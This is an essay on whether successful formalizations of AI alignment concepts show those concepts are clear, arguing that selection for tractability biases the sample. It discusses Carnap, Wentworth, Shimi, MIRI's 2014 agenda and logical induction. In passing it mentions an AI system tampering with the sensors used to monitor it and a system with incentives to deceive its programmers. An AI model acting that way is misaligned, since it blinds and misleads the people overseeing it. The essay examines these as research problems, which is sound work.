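# Selection effects in which AI alignment concepts get formalized

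## Formalizing a concept, and why success is taken as a sign of clarity

AI alignment is the problem of making an AI system pursue what its designers or users intend, including when the system is more capable than they are. Much of the field's vocabulary is informal. Researchers ask whether a system would accept correction, seek power or manipulate its users, and they can argue at length without agreeing on what these terms mean. Some therefore try to formalize the concepts by replacing them with mathematical definitions from which they can prove results. Readers often take a success as a sign that the informal concept was already clear, and a run of successes as a sign that the field's concepts are generally clear. The objection is that researchers formalize the concepts that are easiest to formalize, so their successes may be poor evidence that the other concepts are clear.

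A utility function assigns a number to every outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes an agent prefers. An expected utility maximizer is an idealized agent that picks the action with the highest average utility, weighting each possible outcome by its probability. Optimization is the search for whatever scores highest on some measure. A search exerts more optimization pressure when it covers more options or is better at finding the high-scoring ones. A measure that works well for choosing among ten ordinary options may fail when a powerful search covers millions of strange ones.

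### Explication

The philosopher Rudolf Carnap described in detail what happens when someone swaps a loose concept for an exact one. He called the process explication, the loose concept the explicandum and its replacement the explicatum. In 1950 he set four requirements for the replacement, of which Dutilh Novaes and Reck (2015), in *Carnapian explication, formalisms as cognitive tools, and the paradox of adequate formalization*, treat the first three as central and leave simplicity aside:

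- Similarity: people can use the new concept in most cases where they used the old one, though Carnap allowed considerable differences.
- Exactness: the rules for using it are precise enough to give it a place in a system of scientific concepts.
- Fruitfulness: it supports many general statements, such as empirical laws or theorems.
- Simplicity: it is as simple as the other requirements allow.

All four requirements come in degrees, and on Carnap's view no explicatum is uniquely correct, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methodology* supplement on Carnap explains. He illustrated a trade-off between the requirements with the everyday concept of fish, which once included whales. Zoologists built a narrower concept that excluded them, giving up some similarity to the everyday concept because the new one entered into more biological laws.

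Carnap's work on confirmation shows how much formalizing a concept can change it. Scientists say that evidence E confirms a hypothesis H. Carl Hempel showed in 1945 that some seemingly indisputable truisms about confirmation together imply that every statement confirms every other. Carnap argued that the word covered two relations. Evidence confirms a hypothesis absolutely if P(H | E), the probability of H given E, exceeds some fixed threshold. It confirms the hypothesis incrementally if P(H | E) is greater than P(H), the probability of H before the evidence. If the threshold is 0.9, evidence that raises the probability of H from 0.01 to 0.10 confirms H incrementally but not absolutely, and evidence that lowers it from 0.99 to 0.95 confirms H absolutely but not incrementally. Some of Hempel's truisms hold for one relation and some for the other, so defining the two separately removes the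 paradox. By most accounts this formalization succeeded, and among other things, it showed that the informal concept had been ambiguous.

Dutilh Novaes and Reck argue that similarity and fruitfulness are in tension. A definition that matched the old concept perfectly could reveal nothing new, so a fruitful definition has to differ from it somewhere. They call this the paradox of adequate formalization. Parts of the original concept can be lost over several rounds of formalization. Debates in Plato's Academy used induction, analogy and example. Aristotle's definition of a deductive argument left these out because their conclusions do not follow by necessity, and his formal system then covered only two-premise arguments built from four sentence forms. Each version was more exact than the last but applied to fewer arguments. A definition can also err by including cases that the original concept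 excluded.

The philosopher Peter Strawson objected that explication changes the subject instead of solving the philosophical problem. Carnap answered that many of these problems come from the vagueness of ordinary language, so it does not matter if the original question is lost. That reply is persuasive for Hempel's paradox but less reassuring when the informal concept refers to a danger. If people worry that an AI system will manipulate them, a theorem about a related concept does not address that worry. For alignment, a formal definition is adequate when it keeps the features that made people care about the informal concept.

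### Deconfusion

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long worked on alignment, describes its aim as deconfusion. Nate Soares (2018), in *2018 Update*, explained the term as making it possible to think about a topic "without continuously accidentally spouting nonsense". His example is infinity. A ten-year-old who asks what happens when you subtract infinity from both sides of an equation is confused, and Soares argued that the best mathematicians of 1700 were too. A twenty-year-old today can avoid this confusion because later mathematicians developed coherent concepts and taught them to others.

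This definition doesn't mention mathematics, and one of Soares's own examples of deconfusion that people can pass on is Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, a book of prose arguments about AI risk. Soares argued that researchers need more precision because the more powerful the optimization they apply to a problem, the more exactly they have to aim it. He suspected that current concepts of "optimization" and "aiming" were inadequate for this, and he admitted that he had to be careful to avoid talking nonsense when explaining either. Demski and Garrabrant (2019) describe one source of the difficulty in *Embedded Agency*. Traditional models of rational action treat the agent as cleanly separate from its environment, but a real agent is a physical part of the world it reasons about and is too small to hold a complete model of that world.

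How much mathematics deconfusion requires depends on what people want to do with the result. In *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path*, Rice and Manheim (2022) sort the arguments for MIRI's research by how much each one requires. In the basic deconfusion argument, researchers only need to become much less confused than they are now, and an imprecise theory, or no final theory at all, may be enough. A more ambitious argument requires a theory of rationality exact enough to build an aligned agent from the ground up. The most ambitious requires a theory that predicts roughly what any agent will do, however it was built. Rice and Manheim compare the difference between these last two to the difference between "there exists" and "for all" in logic, because building an aligned agent requires a theory that works for at least one system, while predicting what any agent will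 do requires one that works for every system.

### True Names

John Wentworth's *Why Agent Foundations?* (2022) probably gives the clearest argument that alignment needs mathematical definitions of a particular quality. He starts from Goodhart's law, the observation that a proxy stops being a good proxy once people optimize for it. In his example, planners reward a Soviet nail factory for the number of nails it makes and get tiny, useless ones. When they reward total weight instead, they get lumps of steel. A powerful AI system trained to produce outcomes that look good to people would optimize for looking good far harder than the factory optimized for number or weight.

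Wentworth denies that every proxy must fail and gives a counterexample from security engineering. To stop a device from leaking its internal signals by radio, engineers design it so that the leaked signal has zero correlation with the internal ones. An adversary then recovers information using fourth-order statistics (averages of products of four signal values), which correlation doesn't measure.

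Two signals can have zero correlation and still be dependent. For example, let the internal signal X be −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability, and let the leaked signal Y be X with its sign kept or flipped by a fair coin toss. Positive and negative products cancel, so the average of XY is zero, and so is the correlation. But an adversary who sees Y = 0 knows that X = 0. The dependence shows up in the average of X²Y², which is 2/3. If the signals were independent, it would be 2/3 × 2/3 = 4/9.

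Mutual information catches every dependence of this sort. Its formula is

I(X; Y) = Σ p(x, y) log₂( p(x, y) / (p(x) p(y)) ),

with the sum running over all pairs of values. It is zero exactly when p(x, y) = p(x) p(y) for every pair, that is, when the two signals are independent. In the small case it comes to about 0.92 bits, out of the 1.58 bits that X contains. If engineers do get it to zero, seeing Y leaves the probabilities of X unchanged, and no amount of cleverness in analysing Y will help the adversary.

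Wentworth uses "True Name" for a mathematical formulation that keeps working as intended under strong optimization. He wants True Names for goals, optimizers, world models and abstraction, and perhaps for human values "insofar as such a thing exists". Being mathematical is not enough, since zero correlation is as mathematical as zero mutual information. *Why agent foundations* originally described True Names as sufficiently "precise", but Wentworth changed the word to "robust" after agreeing with a reader's objection in the comments.

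Another commenter there objected to the example itself, because nobody can confirm from a finite sample that mutual information is exactly zero. For example, two independent fair coins may both land heads, heads, tails, and the sample will then show a dependence that does not exist. Wentworth replied that Goodhart's law is about generalization, not approximation. If a proxy is within ε of the true utility for every option, it can underrate the best option by at most ε and overrate the option it selects by at most ε, so maximizing the proxy loses at most 2ε of true utility. The problem arises with proxies that are close in familiar cases and far off elsewhere. The reply is mathematically correct, but it doesn't resolve the commenter's worry about physical devices, because engineers have to establish that the error is small everywhere, including through channels they may not have thought of.

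Wentworth's test for a True Name is to prove, and also to check empirically, that whatever satisfies the definition has the other properties people expect of the concept. He compares this with physics, where people are confident in the modern concept of force largely because of its robust relation to mass and acceleration. The test combines Carnap's criteria of similarity and fruitfulness, and it requires considerably more than a definition and a theorem.

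### From success to clarity

The inference from formalization to clarity has two steps. The first is that if someone has formalized a concept, it must have been clear beforehand. The second is that because researchers have formalized many of the field's concepts, its concepts are generally clear, including those nobody has formalized.

History offers some support for the step about single concepts. Soares points out that individual researchers have often had mostly correct intuitions long before anyone formalized them. Michael Faraday explored electromagnetism through hundreds of pages of laboratory notes and diagrams, and James Clerk Maxwell later expressed their content in a few equations. Archimedes did useful work in what became calculus about two thousand years before anyone could teach it as a subject. Wentworth's example is the one-time pad, a cipher whose security was intuitively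 obvious well before anyone could prove it.

But Soares's essay also discusses infinity, which was a muddled concept until mathematicians formalized it. Confirmation was ambiguous until Carnap split it in two. In these cases formalizing produced the clarity, but the finished definition alone isn't enough to distinguish them from cases like Faraday's. One also needs the earlier record, to see whether people already agreed on examples and whether the definition fit their judgments or contradicted them.

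Alignment researchers have also disagreed about whether a concept that resists formalization can be clear. In one online exchange, a commenter argued that anyone who is no longer confused about something should be able to formalize it with little further effort, so an inability to do so is a warning sign that the confusion remains. On this view, even a formalism that looks useless helps check whether its inventor understands the concept as well as he or she believes. Adam Shimi, an alignment researcher with a background in theoretical computer science, replied that this would mean dismissing much of the field's best work. He cited three ideas that had been useful without a formal definition: deception; the orthogonality thesis, which claims that high intelligence is compatible with almost any goal; and convergent subgoals, which are intermediate aims, such as gaining resources, that help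 with almost any final goal.

By the end, Shimi accepted that a complete deconfusion should permit a mathematical model, and the commenter accepted that people can make progress without one. They still disagreed about how incomplete a concept can be and still be useful. Shimi has the better argument here, because people used the orthogonality thesis to find mistakes in arguments about AI risk without needing a theorem. In *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, Nguyen takes the similarly broad view that conceptual rigor can come from exact definitions, substantive descriptions or illustrative examples.

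Even if the commenter was right that clear concepts can be formalized, failure to formalize a concept would suggest that it is unclear, but success would not guarantee that it is clear. The commenter conceded that a formalization can miss the essence of what people wanted to discuss. Shimi warned about this in *Traps of formalization in deconfusion* (2021) and again in *Alignment Research = Conceptual Alignment Research + Applied Alignment Research* (2021), where he wrote that "what matters is deconfusion, not formalization". Rob Bensinger of MIRI replied that the institute's favourite example, Judea Pearl's mathematics of causality, was a case of deconfusion and not of "merely formalizing". Shimi agreed, but noted that newer work from MIRI had cast doubt on some of Pearl's assumptions.

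Part of the difficulty is that alignment theory has no settled way to find out that a definition is wrong. In *Agent foundations*, Alex Altair (2025) describes the field of that name as not quite mathematics and not quite science. It is the mathematical and philosophical study of what agents, goals and reasoning are. Mathematicians can choose their axioms freely, whereas scientists have to match the world and check by observing it. Altair wants to understand a real phenomenon, agents, by almost exclusively mathematical means, and is still working out which mathematical objects are the right ones. Altair thinks experiments on current AI models do not help, because those models do not yet display the phenomenon. Altair is nonetheless "pretty sure" that natural concepts of a corrigible agent (one that accepts correction) and of a safe powerful optimizer exist.

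Altair's model for this kind of work is the theory of computation. Once Alan Turing and others had the right definition of computing, they could prove a great deal without building anything. Readers questioned this history because Turing wrote his 1936 paper to solve a problem in pure logic, not to improve computers, and Altair accepted the correction. In a long critical comment, one reader also asked how anyone could discover that such a theory was mistaken if it made no claims about humans or existing AI systems. Altair answered that the theory is meant to apply to reality eventually, but that there is no finished theory to check yet.

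The same critic doubted that computation is a fair comparison, since it may be unusual in having such a neat mathematical account. The critic added that people remember the mathematics that proved useful and forget the far larger amount that didn't. Another commenter replied that relativity, information theory, Turing machines and other concepts came largely from armchair thinking, and that most experiments are forgotten too. These examples show that armchair thinking can work, but because they are all successes, they don't show how often it works or for what sort of concept.

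## The selection argument, premise by premise

The astrophysicist Eddington (1939), in *The Philosophy of Physical Science*, illustrated the risk of generalizing from selected cases with a story about a scientist who studies fish. The scientist casts a net into the ocean and concludes from the catch that no sea creature is less than two inches long and that all sea creatures have gills. Every later catch fits both conclusions. When an onlooker objects that the sea has plenty of smaller creatures that this net cannot catch, the scientist answers that "what my net can't catch isn't a fish".

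A more tactful onlooker then draws attention to the net. Broad explained in *Sir Arthur Eddington's The Philosophy of Physical Science* that anyone who had noticed the mesh size could have worked out the rule about length without looking at any fish. That person would have worded it instead as a rule about the fish this net can catch.

### Selection effects and their relatives

A selection effect is a distortion that arises when the process that picks the observed cases is related to the thing people are judging. Suppose the water holds 1,000 creatures, and the net misses all 700 that are under two inches long and catches one in ten of the others. All 30 creatures in the catch are over two inches long, compared with 30 percent of those in the water. Suppose also that 80 percent of the creatures have gills, whatever their length. About 24 of the 30 caught will then have gills, which is again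 80 percent. The catch gives a badly wrong answer about length but a good one about gills, because a creature's chance of being caught depends only on its length.

Nick Bostrom's *A Primer on the Anthropic Principle* gives a real example of a selection effect. In 1936 the *Literary Digest*, an American magazine, ran a postal poll and predicted that Alf Landon would easily beat Franklin Roosevelt in the presidential election. Roosevelt won by a landslide. The magazine had taken its addresses mainly from telephone books and car registries, which left out many poor voters, who strongly favoured Roosevelt.

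Several other effects can cause a selection effect or look like one. One is the streetlight effect, which is searching where it is easiest to look instead of where the thing sought is likely to be. It is named after a joke about a drunk man who lost his keys in a park but looks for them under a streetlight because the light is better there. Suppose a field has forty informal concepts that need definitions, and ten researchers each take a different one of the ten that look easiest. This need not mislead anyone, because researchers who say openly that they picked easy concepts give readers no false impression of the other thirty.

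Six of the ten then give up. Looking only at the remaining four risks survivorship bias, which arises when some cases drop out. Bostrom gives the example of an investor who looks up how shares have performed over the past century. The best records come from the American and British exchanges, partly because wars, revolutions and currency collapses destroyed exchanges elsewhere.

Two of the four researchers who finish discover that their definitions have absurd consequences, so they don't publish them. This is publication bias. A funder then starts paying the other two by the theorem, and they produce many theorems that nobody needs. This is Goodhart's law, which, unlike the other effects, requires somebody to be pursuing a measure. A reader who sees two published definitions and concludes that all forty concepts are clear is mistaken, even if everyone was honest and no funder counted theorems.

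### What makes a concept tractable

In alignment research, tractability filters which concepts get formalized. A concept is tractable if researchers can make visible progress on it now, using existing mathematics and methods. Tractability has at least four parts, and each can diverge from the concept's importance and clarity.

Some concepts resemble things that mathematicians already know how to handle, but that doesn't make them important. Noughts and crosses fits existing game theory perfectly, and hardly anything depends on the game. Available mathematics doesn't guarantee clarity either, since scientists were still using "confirmation" in two senses when probability theory was ready for use. A concept can also be clear before there is any mathematics for it. Sailors could tell a reef knot from a granny knot long before there was a mathematical theory of knots.

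A concept is also easier to formalize if it depends on few others that lack definitions. A theorist can define an agent's preference between outcomes with little more than a set of outcomes and a record of choices. Defining manipulation requires an account of belief, influence and what the person would otherwise have decided, and manipulation is probably the more important concept for safety. But having few undefined terms isn't the same as being clear. Early set theory had essentially one, membership, and Bertrand Russell still derived a contradiction from the theory by considering the set of all sets that are not members of themselves. Lying depends on belief, assertion and intention, which are all hard to define, yet people agree about most cases of it.

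Researchers are also drawn to concepts that yield checkable results. A mathematician can check a proof line by line, but this only establishes that the theorem follows from the definition, not that the definition fits the concept. Some dangers are important because they interfere with checking. For example, an AI system that tampers with the sensors people use to monitor it removes the evidence of the tampering. Even a clear question with a definite answer can be impossible to check, such as how many people sneezed on 1 January 1500.

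Finally, some work is easier to publish. A theorem or a small experiment is enough for a paper, but a year spent finding out why six definitions of manipulation fail usually isn't. In a discussion of alignment research, one commenter pointed out that Darwin and Einstein went years without publishable results on their main questions. Publishability is also a poor guide to clarity, because reviewers may be more impressed by a definition in advanced mathematics than by an equally good one that uses simple graphs.

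### The argument

The objection to treating formalization as evidence of clarity has five steps:

1. Researchers choose which concepts to formalize partly by tractability.
2. When a concept is hard, they often formalize an easier version of it.
3. They seldom record failed attempts.
4. So the formalized concepts are not a fair sample of the field's concepts.
5. So success in formalizing them does not show that the field's concepts are generally clear.

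The first three steps are claims about how researchers behave, which evidence could confirm or refute, and the last two are inferences. Someone can accept all five and still think every published definition is excellent.

### Alice, Bob and Carol

The fullest account of how researchers come to work on tractable problems is Wentworth's post-mortem on the field, *The Field of AI Alignment* (December 2024). Wentworth accused most alignment researchers of streetlighting, or searching where it is easiest to look. He took the charge as given and linked to other essays for the arguments, so the post explains how streetlighting could arise but does not measure how common it is.

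In Wentworth's main model, two new researchers, Alice and Bob, finish similar computer science courses and start working on alignment, perhaps with a short grant. Alice works on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting an AI system to report what it knows even when people cannot check. Bob works on debate, a proposal in which AI systems argue against each other to help a human judge find the truth. After a few months, Alice understands why her problem is hard, correctly concludes that she is making no progress, and moves to technical governance. She might instead have burned out or lost her funding for lack of results. Bob has some toy results, feels that he is making progress, and continues, and funders keep paying him. It is easy to see that Bob is producing something, but very hard to measure how much his work helps humanity survive. If this happens across the field, most people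 end up working on easy problems, whether or not those problems matter. Wentworth allows that the easy problems may be the right ones.

He thinks companies select ideas in a similar way. The head of an AI company wants to win the race to build powerful AI and also needs a safety strategy. One safety thinker believes racing is incompatible with safety, while another has views that allow some racing. The company adopts a version of the second thinker's view, which is more convenient.

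Wentworth does not think selection is the whole explanation, because individual newcomers also drift towards easy problems. His example is Carol, who is studying the same problem as Alice. She notices that a system could tamper with its sensors, which would make some failures undetectable and ruin the feedback that researchers rely on for training and testing. She briefly wonders whether anyone could solve the problem without trusting the sensors at all, but she sees no way to start, and within seconds she flinches away and returns to something easier. Later she may justify this by saying that the problem is impossible without some simplifying assumption, that an easier version is useful progress, or that her work will help with near-term systems, which can then solve the rest. Most often she doesn't think about it, because the people around her treat her work as useful.

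The story of Alice and Bob is more convincing than the story of Carol because it assumes only that people tend to stop when they get nowhere and that funders prefer visible output. The flinch in Carol's story is a claim about what other people think, and Wentworth apologized in advance for speculating about it. One commenter doubted that people flinch, since people in the field earn respect by pointing out new difficulties. Another replied that five years earlier people had said almost openly that the real problems were too hard and that they needed to eat. Someone who had met 100 to 200 people in AI safety thought that the vast majority did tractable, comfortable work, while someone else thought that about 90 percent of the alignment researchers they knew were doing work that looked helpful for the main problem. These commenters probably know different people, and their impressions are weak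 evidence.

Tractability can determine what the field produces even if nobody considers it when choosing a problem, because researchers like Alice leave and those like Bob stay. The selection argument therefore holds even if conscientious researchers choose problems for their importance and only hope that they will be tractable, as may be true of Alice. There is also evidence that some researchers do consider tractability. Several of Wentworth's critics conceded that the practice exists when they defended it as sensible prioritization, and MIRI openly used tractability as a criterion in its 2014 research agenda.

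Leo Gao, an AI researcher, raised a different objection. Some language researchers used to insist that neural networks only imitated the surface of language without progressing toward real understanding, and Gao thought this view had become steadily harder to defend. Wentworth answered that he could accept a field in which most work is poor, but that in alignment the most popular work is poor. Gao replied that for a long time the most popular work on AI capabilities wasn't what succeeded either, and that the early paper on scaling laws, which showed how performance improves with size, went almost unnoticed. Gao's argument is a good reason not to dismiss easy work as useless, but it doesn't affect the first premise, which is about how people choose their work, not whether they choose well.

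### Whether theorists are exempt

Most people who formalize concepts are theorists, but Wentworth mostly criticizes the field's mainstream, which experiments on current AI models. He says that some people can make headway on the hard problems, such as those he met at ILIAD, an alignment theory conference, though he adds that theorists are not the only ones. He thinks the people he met there saw ways to approach the problems and so were at little risk of flinching. The field was not losing them either, because many "were in fact doing work and making progress".

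But Bob was making progress too. On Wentworth's own model, most people at a theory conference would have progress to show, whether they had found a way into a hard problem or moved to an easier one. Anyone who had spent two years failing to define manipulation would probably have changed jobs by then. The progress at ILIAD is therefore weak evidence that its theorists had escaped the selection.

The argument applies equally to two theorists. One tries to define manipulation and fills a notebook with counterexamples to her own definitions. The other proves a theorem about an agent with unlimited computing power. A funder who cannot judge which concept matters more can only compare what they produced, and is likely to see the theorem as more progress.

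Wentworth's explanation of where traction comes from makes this more likely. He recommends recruiting people with roughly the technical ability of a physics postdoc, mostly because, as he said in the comments, they know so much applied mathematics. They notice that a hard problem resembles a familiar one and borrow the tools that worked there. This is a good way to make progress, and knowing more tools widens the range of concepts a researcher can work on, but it still favours concepts that resemble ones for which the mathematics already exists.

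Two people have also commented on MIRI, the best-known organization doing this kind of theory. One commenter's understanding was that around 2012 its leaders thought several problems had to be solved, and concentrated on decision theory, the study of rational choice, because it was the easiest area to hire researchers for. The commenter guessed that decision theory had once taken up about 30 percent of researchers' time, and asked for corrections. Vanessa Kosoy, a theorist whom MIRI used to support, thought that it had made important progress but had tended to look for problems that fit its tools, instead of starting with the problems and looking for suitable tools.

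The same commenter thought that persevering with unpromising ideas had probably done as much harm as streetlighting, and pointed to leading research agendas from 2018 that had since made little progress. Theorists who stay on a hard problem for years without results don't behave like Alice, so the model may describe them less well. But their persistence affects who works in the field more than which concepts get defined, because a concept that someone has spent ten years failing to formalize still has no definition.

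Readers also disputed the idea that skill protects people. Wentworth blamed the field's problems largely on recruitment through university clubs. Ryan Kidd of MATS, a research training programme, replied that only about 20 percent of its recent participants were undergraduates. Another commenter argued that skilled people follow bad incentives as readily as anyone else. A later reviewer thought most of the post was someone with a taste for physics-like research complaining that others don't share it. A more favourable reviewer found the flinching model insightful but thought people can also do great alignment work by following their curiosity, without aiming directly at the hard problem.

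Some commenters thought theorists were more exposed, because they get so little feedback on whether their mathematics is leading anywhere useful. Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, who helped organize ILIAD and considers theory neglected, still objected to the dismissal of mainstream work. He relayed Adam Shai's remark that making an idea concrete in an experiment or model is one of the main ways to check it against reality.

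In his exchange with Gao, Wentworth suggested a better test than progress, which is to ask whether a piece of work is general enough to stay relevant once researchers have solved the rest of the problem. A definition could pass this test even if it was easy to find. But the test is hard to apply because nobody knows what the rest of the solution looks like, and theorists disagree even about which problems are the hard ones.

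### Easier versions of hard concepts

Substitution means formalizing an easier version of a concept and treating the result as a formalization of the original. The original is then counted as a success even though only the easier version has been formalized.

Adam Shimi's *Traps of formalization in deconfusion* describes how this can happen without any intention to mislead. In the first trap, which he calls obsessive formalization, a researcher who is tired of a muddled discussion rushes to write down a mathematical definition and study it. Relieved to be doing mathematics again, the researcher doesn't check carefully whether the definition fits the concept. Shimi admits he did this with goal-directedness, roughly the extent to which a system behaves as if it were pursuing a goal. He had also written a post arguing that he didn't really need to look at the concept's applications, and later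 decided he was wrong.

The second trap is judging a definition by the standards of mathematics, such as complexity, elegance and generality, when the aim is to remove confusion. An elegant definition can still leave out a crucial detail of the concept. Shimi argues that most deconfusion needs only basic mathematics, and lists three recent formalizations he admires: Alex Turner's of power-seeking, Wentworth's of abstraction and Scott Garrabrant's of time and causality. They use permutations, simple graphs, sets and elementary probability.

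This inference has the same weakness as the ichthyologist's. The list of successes would look the same if the concepts that need harder mathematics had not yet been defined. Shimi mentions one possible exception, infra-Bayesianism, which uses measure theory and functional analysis. It is Kosoy's theory of how an agent can learn when none of its hypotheses describes the world exactly.

The main objection to the second premise is that all science simplifies. Physicists who ignore friction are still studying motion. In the discussion of Wentworth's post, a critic of agent foundations complained that researchers in the field sometimes give their agents infinite computing power, or a strict boundary between their decisions and the outside world. Another commenter replied that machine learning theorists do the same. For example, the standard proof that neural networks can approximate almost any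 function sets no limit on the size of the network. The commenter added that agent foundations researchers are the ones who have tried to do without the strict boundary, as in the work on embedded agency.

That reply is right but incomplete. Simplification becomes substitution only when it removes the feature that made people care about the concept. A model that ignores friction works well for a planet's orbit but is useless for designing car brakes. Similarly, assuming unlimited computing power is harmless when the question is what an ideal reasoner would conclude from some evidence, but it is a serious omission when the worry is about the shortcuts a limited reasoner will take. The premise therefore needs support from particular cases, where one can compare the definition with the worry behind it.

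Shimi also suggests ways to avoid the first trap. A researcher can delay the mathematics, list examples that do and don't fit the concept, or build several models that contradict each other. It also helps to imagine that the definition has failed and look for where. One commenter advised working through at least three different uses of a concept before expecting a good definition. A definition that survives these checks is much less likely to be a substitute for the concept, but few readers can tell from a finished theorem whether its author did them.

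### Failures that leave no record

Bostrom quotes a story by Francis Bacon in which people in a temple show a man a picture of those who escaped shipwreck after making vows to the gods. They ask whether he now admits the power of the gods. He asks where they have painted the people who drowned after making their vows.

Alignment researchers may record their failures better than researchers in most fields do. They publish much of their work on open forums, where no journal editor turns away negative results, and some describe what went wrong. MIRI, for example, "essentially declared defeat", in Kosoy's words. But when one commenter on Wentworth's post urged people to write up negative results, another replied that unreported ones had wasted a great deal of effort in cognitive neuroscience. The second commenter suspected that alignment researchers also report progress more often than the lack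 of it.

Failures to define a concept are also harder to write up than failed experiments. An experiment that finds no effect still produces a number. When an informal argument fails, as Shimi describes it, the researcher may be unable to give a clear reason. The claim may have been false, or it may have been true but stated in badly chosen terms. Researchers do publish one kind of failure, a proof that no definition can meet certain conditions. But they have to state the conditions exactly before they can prove this, so even the published failures are likely to come from the more tractable concepts.

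The third premise is plausible, but it rests on impressions. Nobody in these discussions had counted attempts, and abandoned attempts are hard to count.

### From the sample to the field

A theorist could deny that the formalized concepts are a biased sample by saying that an idea nobody can formalize was never a proper concept, so the formalized concepts are the only ones there are. Eddington's ichthyologist defends his sample in the same way, saying that anything small enough to slip through his two-inch net is not a fish. Eddington had some sympathy with him, because physicists limit themselves to what they can observe and a fishmonger has no interest in fish that nobody can catch. The defence is weaker in alignment, because a problem that nobody can formalize can still cause harm.

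The gills pose a harder problem for the argument. Concepts selected for tractability are an unfair sample only if tractable concepts tend to be clearer than others. The examples of knots, lying and set theory suggest that the connection is loose. If there were no connection, the formalized concepts would be unusually tractable but no clearer than the rest, and their clarity would be good evidence about the others. There probably is some connection, though. If people disagree about which cases count as manipulation, a theorist has no agreed examples to test a definition against, and reviewers have no agreed way to tell whether it succeeds.

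Some researchers may even select in the opposite direction. People who do deconfusion deliberately look for muddled concepts, so judging the field by the concepts they choose would be too pessimistic. If they had taken on the most muddled concepts in alignment and formalized them all, there would be good reason to expect the others to be easier. But a list of successes leaves out the failed attempts. Whether the list makes the field's concepts look clearer or more muddled than they are depends on how many attempts failed, which nobody knows.

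The conclusion needs a similar qualification. It would be more accurate to call the successes weak evidence of general clarity than no evidence, and how weak depends on the strength of the selection. A few good formalizations are enough to refute the claim that every alignment concept is hopelessly confused, and a success counts for more when most people expected the concept to resist formalization. The argument also gives no reason to think that the remaining concepts are muddled, since the formalized ones would be just as clear if no alignment concepts were muddled.

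A larger catch from the same net would not help the ichthyologist judge how many small fish there are. If the net had picked up creatures at random, as Bostrom notes of a similar example, a hundred large fish would have been good evidence that few small ones remained. Nobody is going to assign alignment concepts to researchers at random, so the nearest substitute is a list of problems written down before anyone knew which would be formalized, with a record of what happened to each.

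## Which problems on one early agenda received formal answers

MIRI published a technical agenda by Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein on 23 December 2014 (MIRI, *Our new technical research agenda overview*, 2014). Its first title was *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests*. Soares and Fallenstein (2014) kept the same six topics when they revised it as *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*. They start from three challenges: building an agent that reliably pursues the goals it has, making it tolerate its programmers' mistakes, and specifying beneficial goals. Four of the topics belong to the first challenge, and each of the other two challenges has one topic.

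Soares and Fallenstein chose problems by four criteria. A problem had to be tractable, meaning concrete and open to immediate progress. It had to be uncrowded, so they left out program verification, which they considered crucial but which already had an active community. It had to be focused, meaning useful specifically for aligning AI systems and not just for making them more capable. Finally, it had to be something people could not safely delegate to machines. Their example is error tolerance, because nobody should ask a system with incentives to deceive its programmers to design a system without those incentives.

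They also wrote that, of the three challenges, reliable agent design had the most questions that were tractable at the time. Accordingly, eight of the fourteen technical problems on their list are about reliable design, three are about error tolerance and three are about specifying values. They labelled a fifteenth problem, on moral uncertainty, as philosophical. They acknowledged that a more intuitive list might put more emphasis on constraining AI systems or teaching them values.

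All of these problems had already passed as tractable, so the list shows what happened to them after that first selection.

### Uncertainty about logic

Logical uncertainty is the clearest success on the list. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) distinguishes two reasons why someone might not know what a computer will output. They may not know the input, or they may know both the program and the input but not have had time to work out the result. New observations remove the first kind of uncertainty, while thinking for longer removes the second, which is called logical uncertainty.

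Standard probability theory doesn't allow for logical uncertainty. It requires B to be at least as probable as A whenever A implies B. Let φ be the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. If φ is true, every statement implies it, including 1 + 1 = 2, so anyone certain that 1 + 1 = 2 must also be certain of φ. If φ is false, its probability must be zero, by similar reasoning. But a sensible person who hasn't calculated the digit would give φ a probability of about 10 percent.

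Statisticians and logicians had worked on logical uncertainty since at least 1950. Soares and Fallenstein divided what remained into two problems: how a reasoner with limited powers of deduction could approximate a consistent set of probabilities, and which probabilities it should start from. Marcus Hutter and colleagues had proposed an attractive starting point in 2013, but Will Sawin and Abram Demski proved that no computer could approximate it. Soares and Fallenstein thought it was still unclear which properties of a starting point were desirable and which were possible. They also narrowed the question to sentences of formal logic, and admitted that they didn't know how much of a realistic agent's reasoning this would cover.

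### Prices that no efficient trader can exploit

Garrabrant and colleagues at MIRI treat probabilities as prices in a market. A share in a sentence pays $1 if the sentence is true, so a price of 30 cents stands for a probability of 30 percent. Prices change daily, while a deductive process, such as a theorem prover, keeps adding to a list of proved sentences. A trader is a program that responds to each day's prices by buying and selling shares. A trader is efficiently computable if its running time on day n grows no faster than a polynomial in n, such as n² or n³.

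The value of a trader's shares is often unknown, because nobody has yet proved or disproved the sentences. The definition therefore uses their value in every plausible world, which is any way of labelling sentences true or false that fits what the deductive process has proved so far. A trader exploits the market if these values, taken over all days, have a lower limit but no upper limit, so that it risks a finite amount for unlimited possible gain. A market meets the logical induction criterion, and is called a logical inductor, if no efficiently computable trader exploits it.

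Suppose a market always prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents, a trader buys one share a day, and a proof of this appears on day 10. On day 9 the trader has spent $4.50, and in the worst plausible world its shares are worthless. From day 10 on, each share is certain to be worth $1, so the trader is $5 ahead that day and $500 ahead on day 1,000. The trader exploits the market because it never risked more than $4.50 and its profit grows without limit. The price has to rise to $1 to prevent this.

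A trader can also profit without knowing which sentences are true. Suppose neither of two sentences can be proved, but it can be proved that at least one is true. If their prices are 20 and 30 cents, ten shares of each cost $5 in total. Once the deductive process has proved that at least one sentence is true, the shares are worth at least $10 in every plausible world. A trader that repeats this purchase exploits the market because its prices are inconsistent.

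### How the market finds its prices

The main theorem is that a computer can run a market that meets the criterion, whatever the deductive process. The algorithm has three parts.

The first part takes a trader and a budget of b dollars and scales down the trades so that the trader can't lose more than b dollars in any plausible world. If the trader would have stayed within the budget, its trades don't change.

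The second part combines all the efficiently computable traders into one firm. A program can list them one after another, and trader k joins the firm on day k. The version of trader k with budget b gets a weight of 2^(−k−b). The most the firm can ever lose is then

Σ b × 2^(−k−b) = $2,

with the sum running over all positive whole numbers k and b. If some trader could make unlimited profits, the firm would receive a fixed fraction of them, and the others could lose it no more than $2. So if any efficient trader exploits the market, the firm does too.

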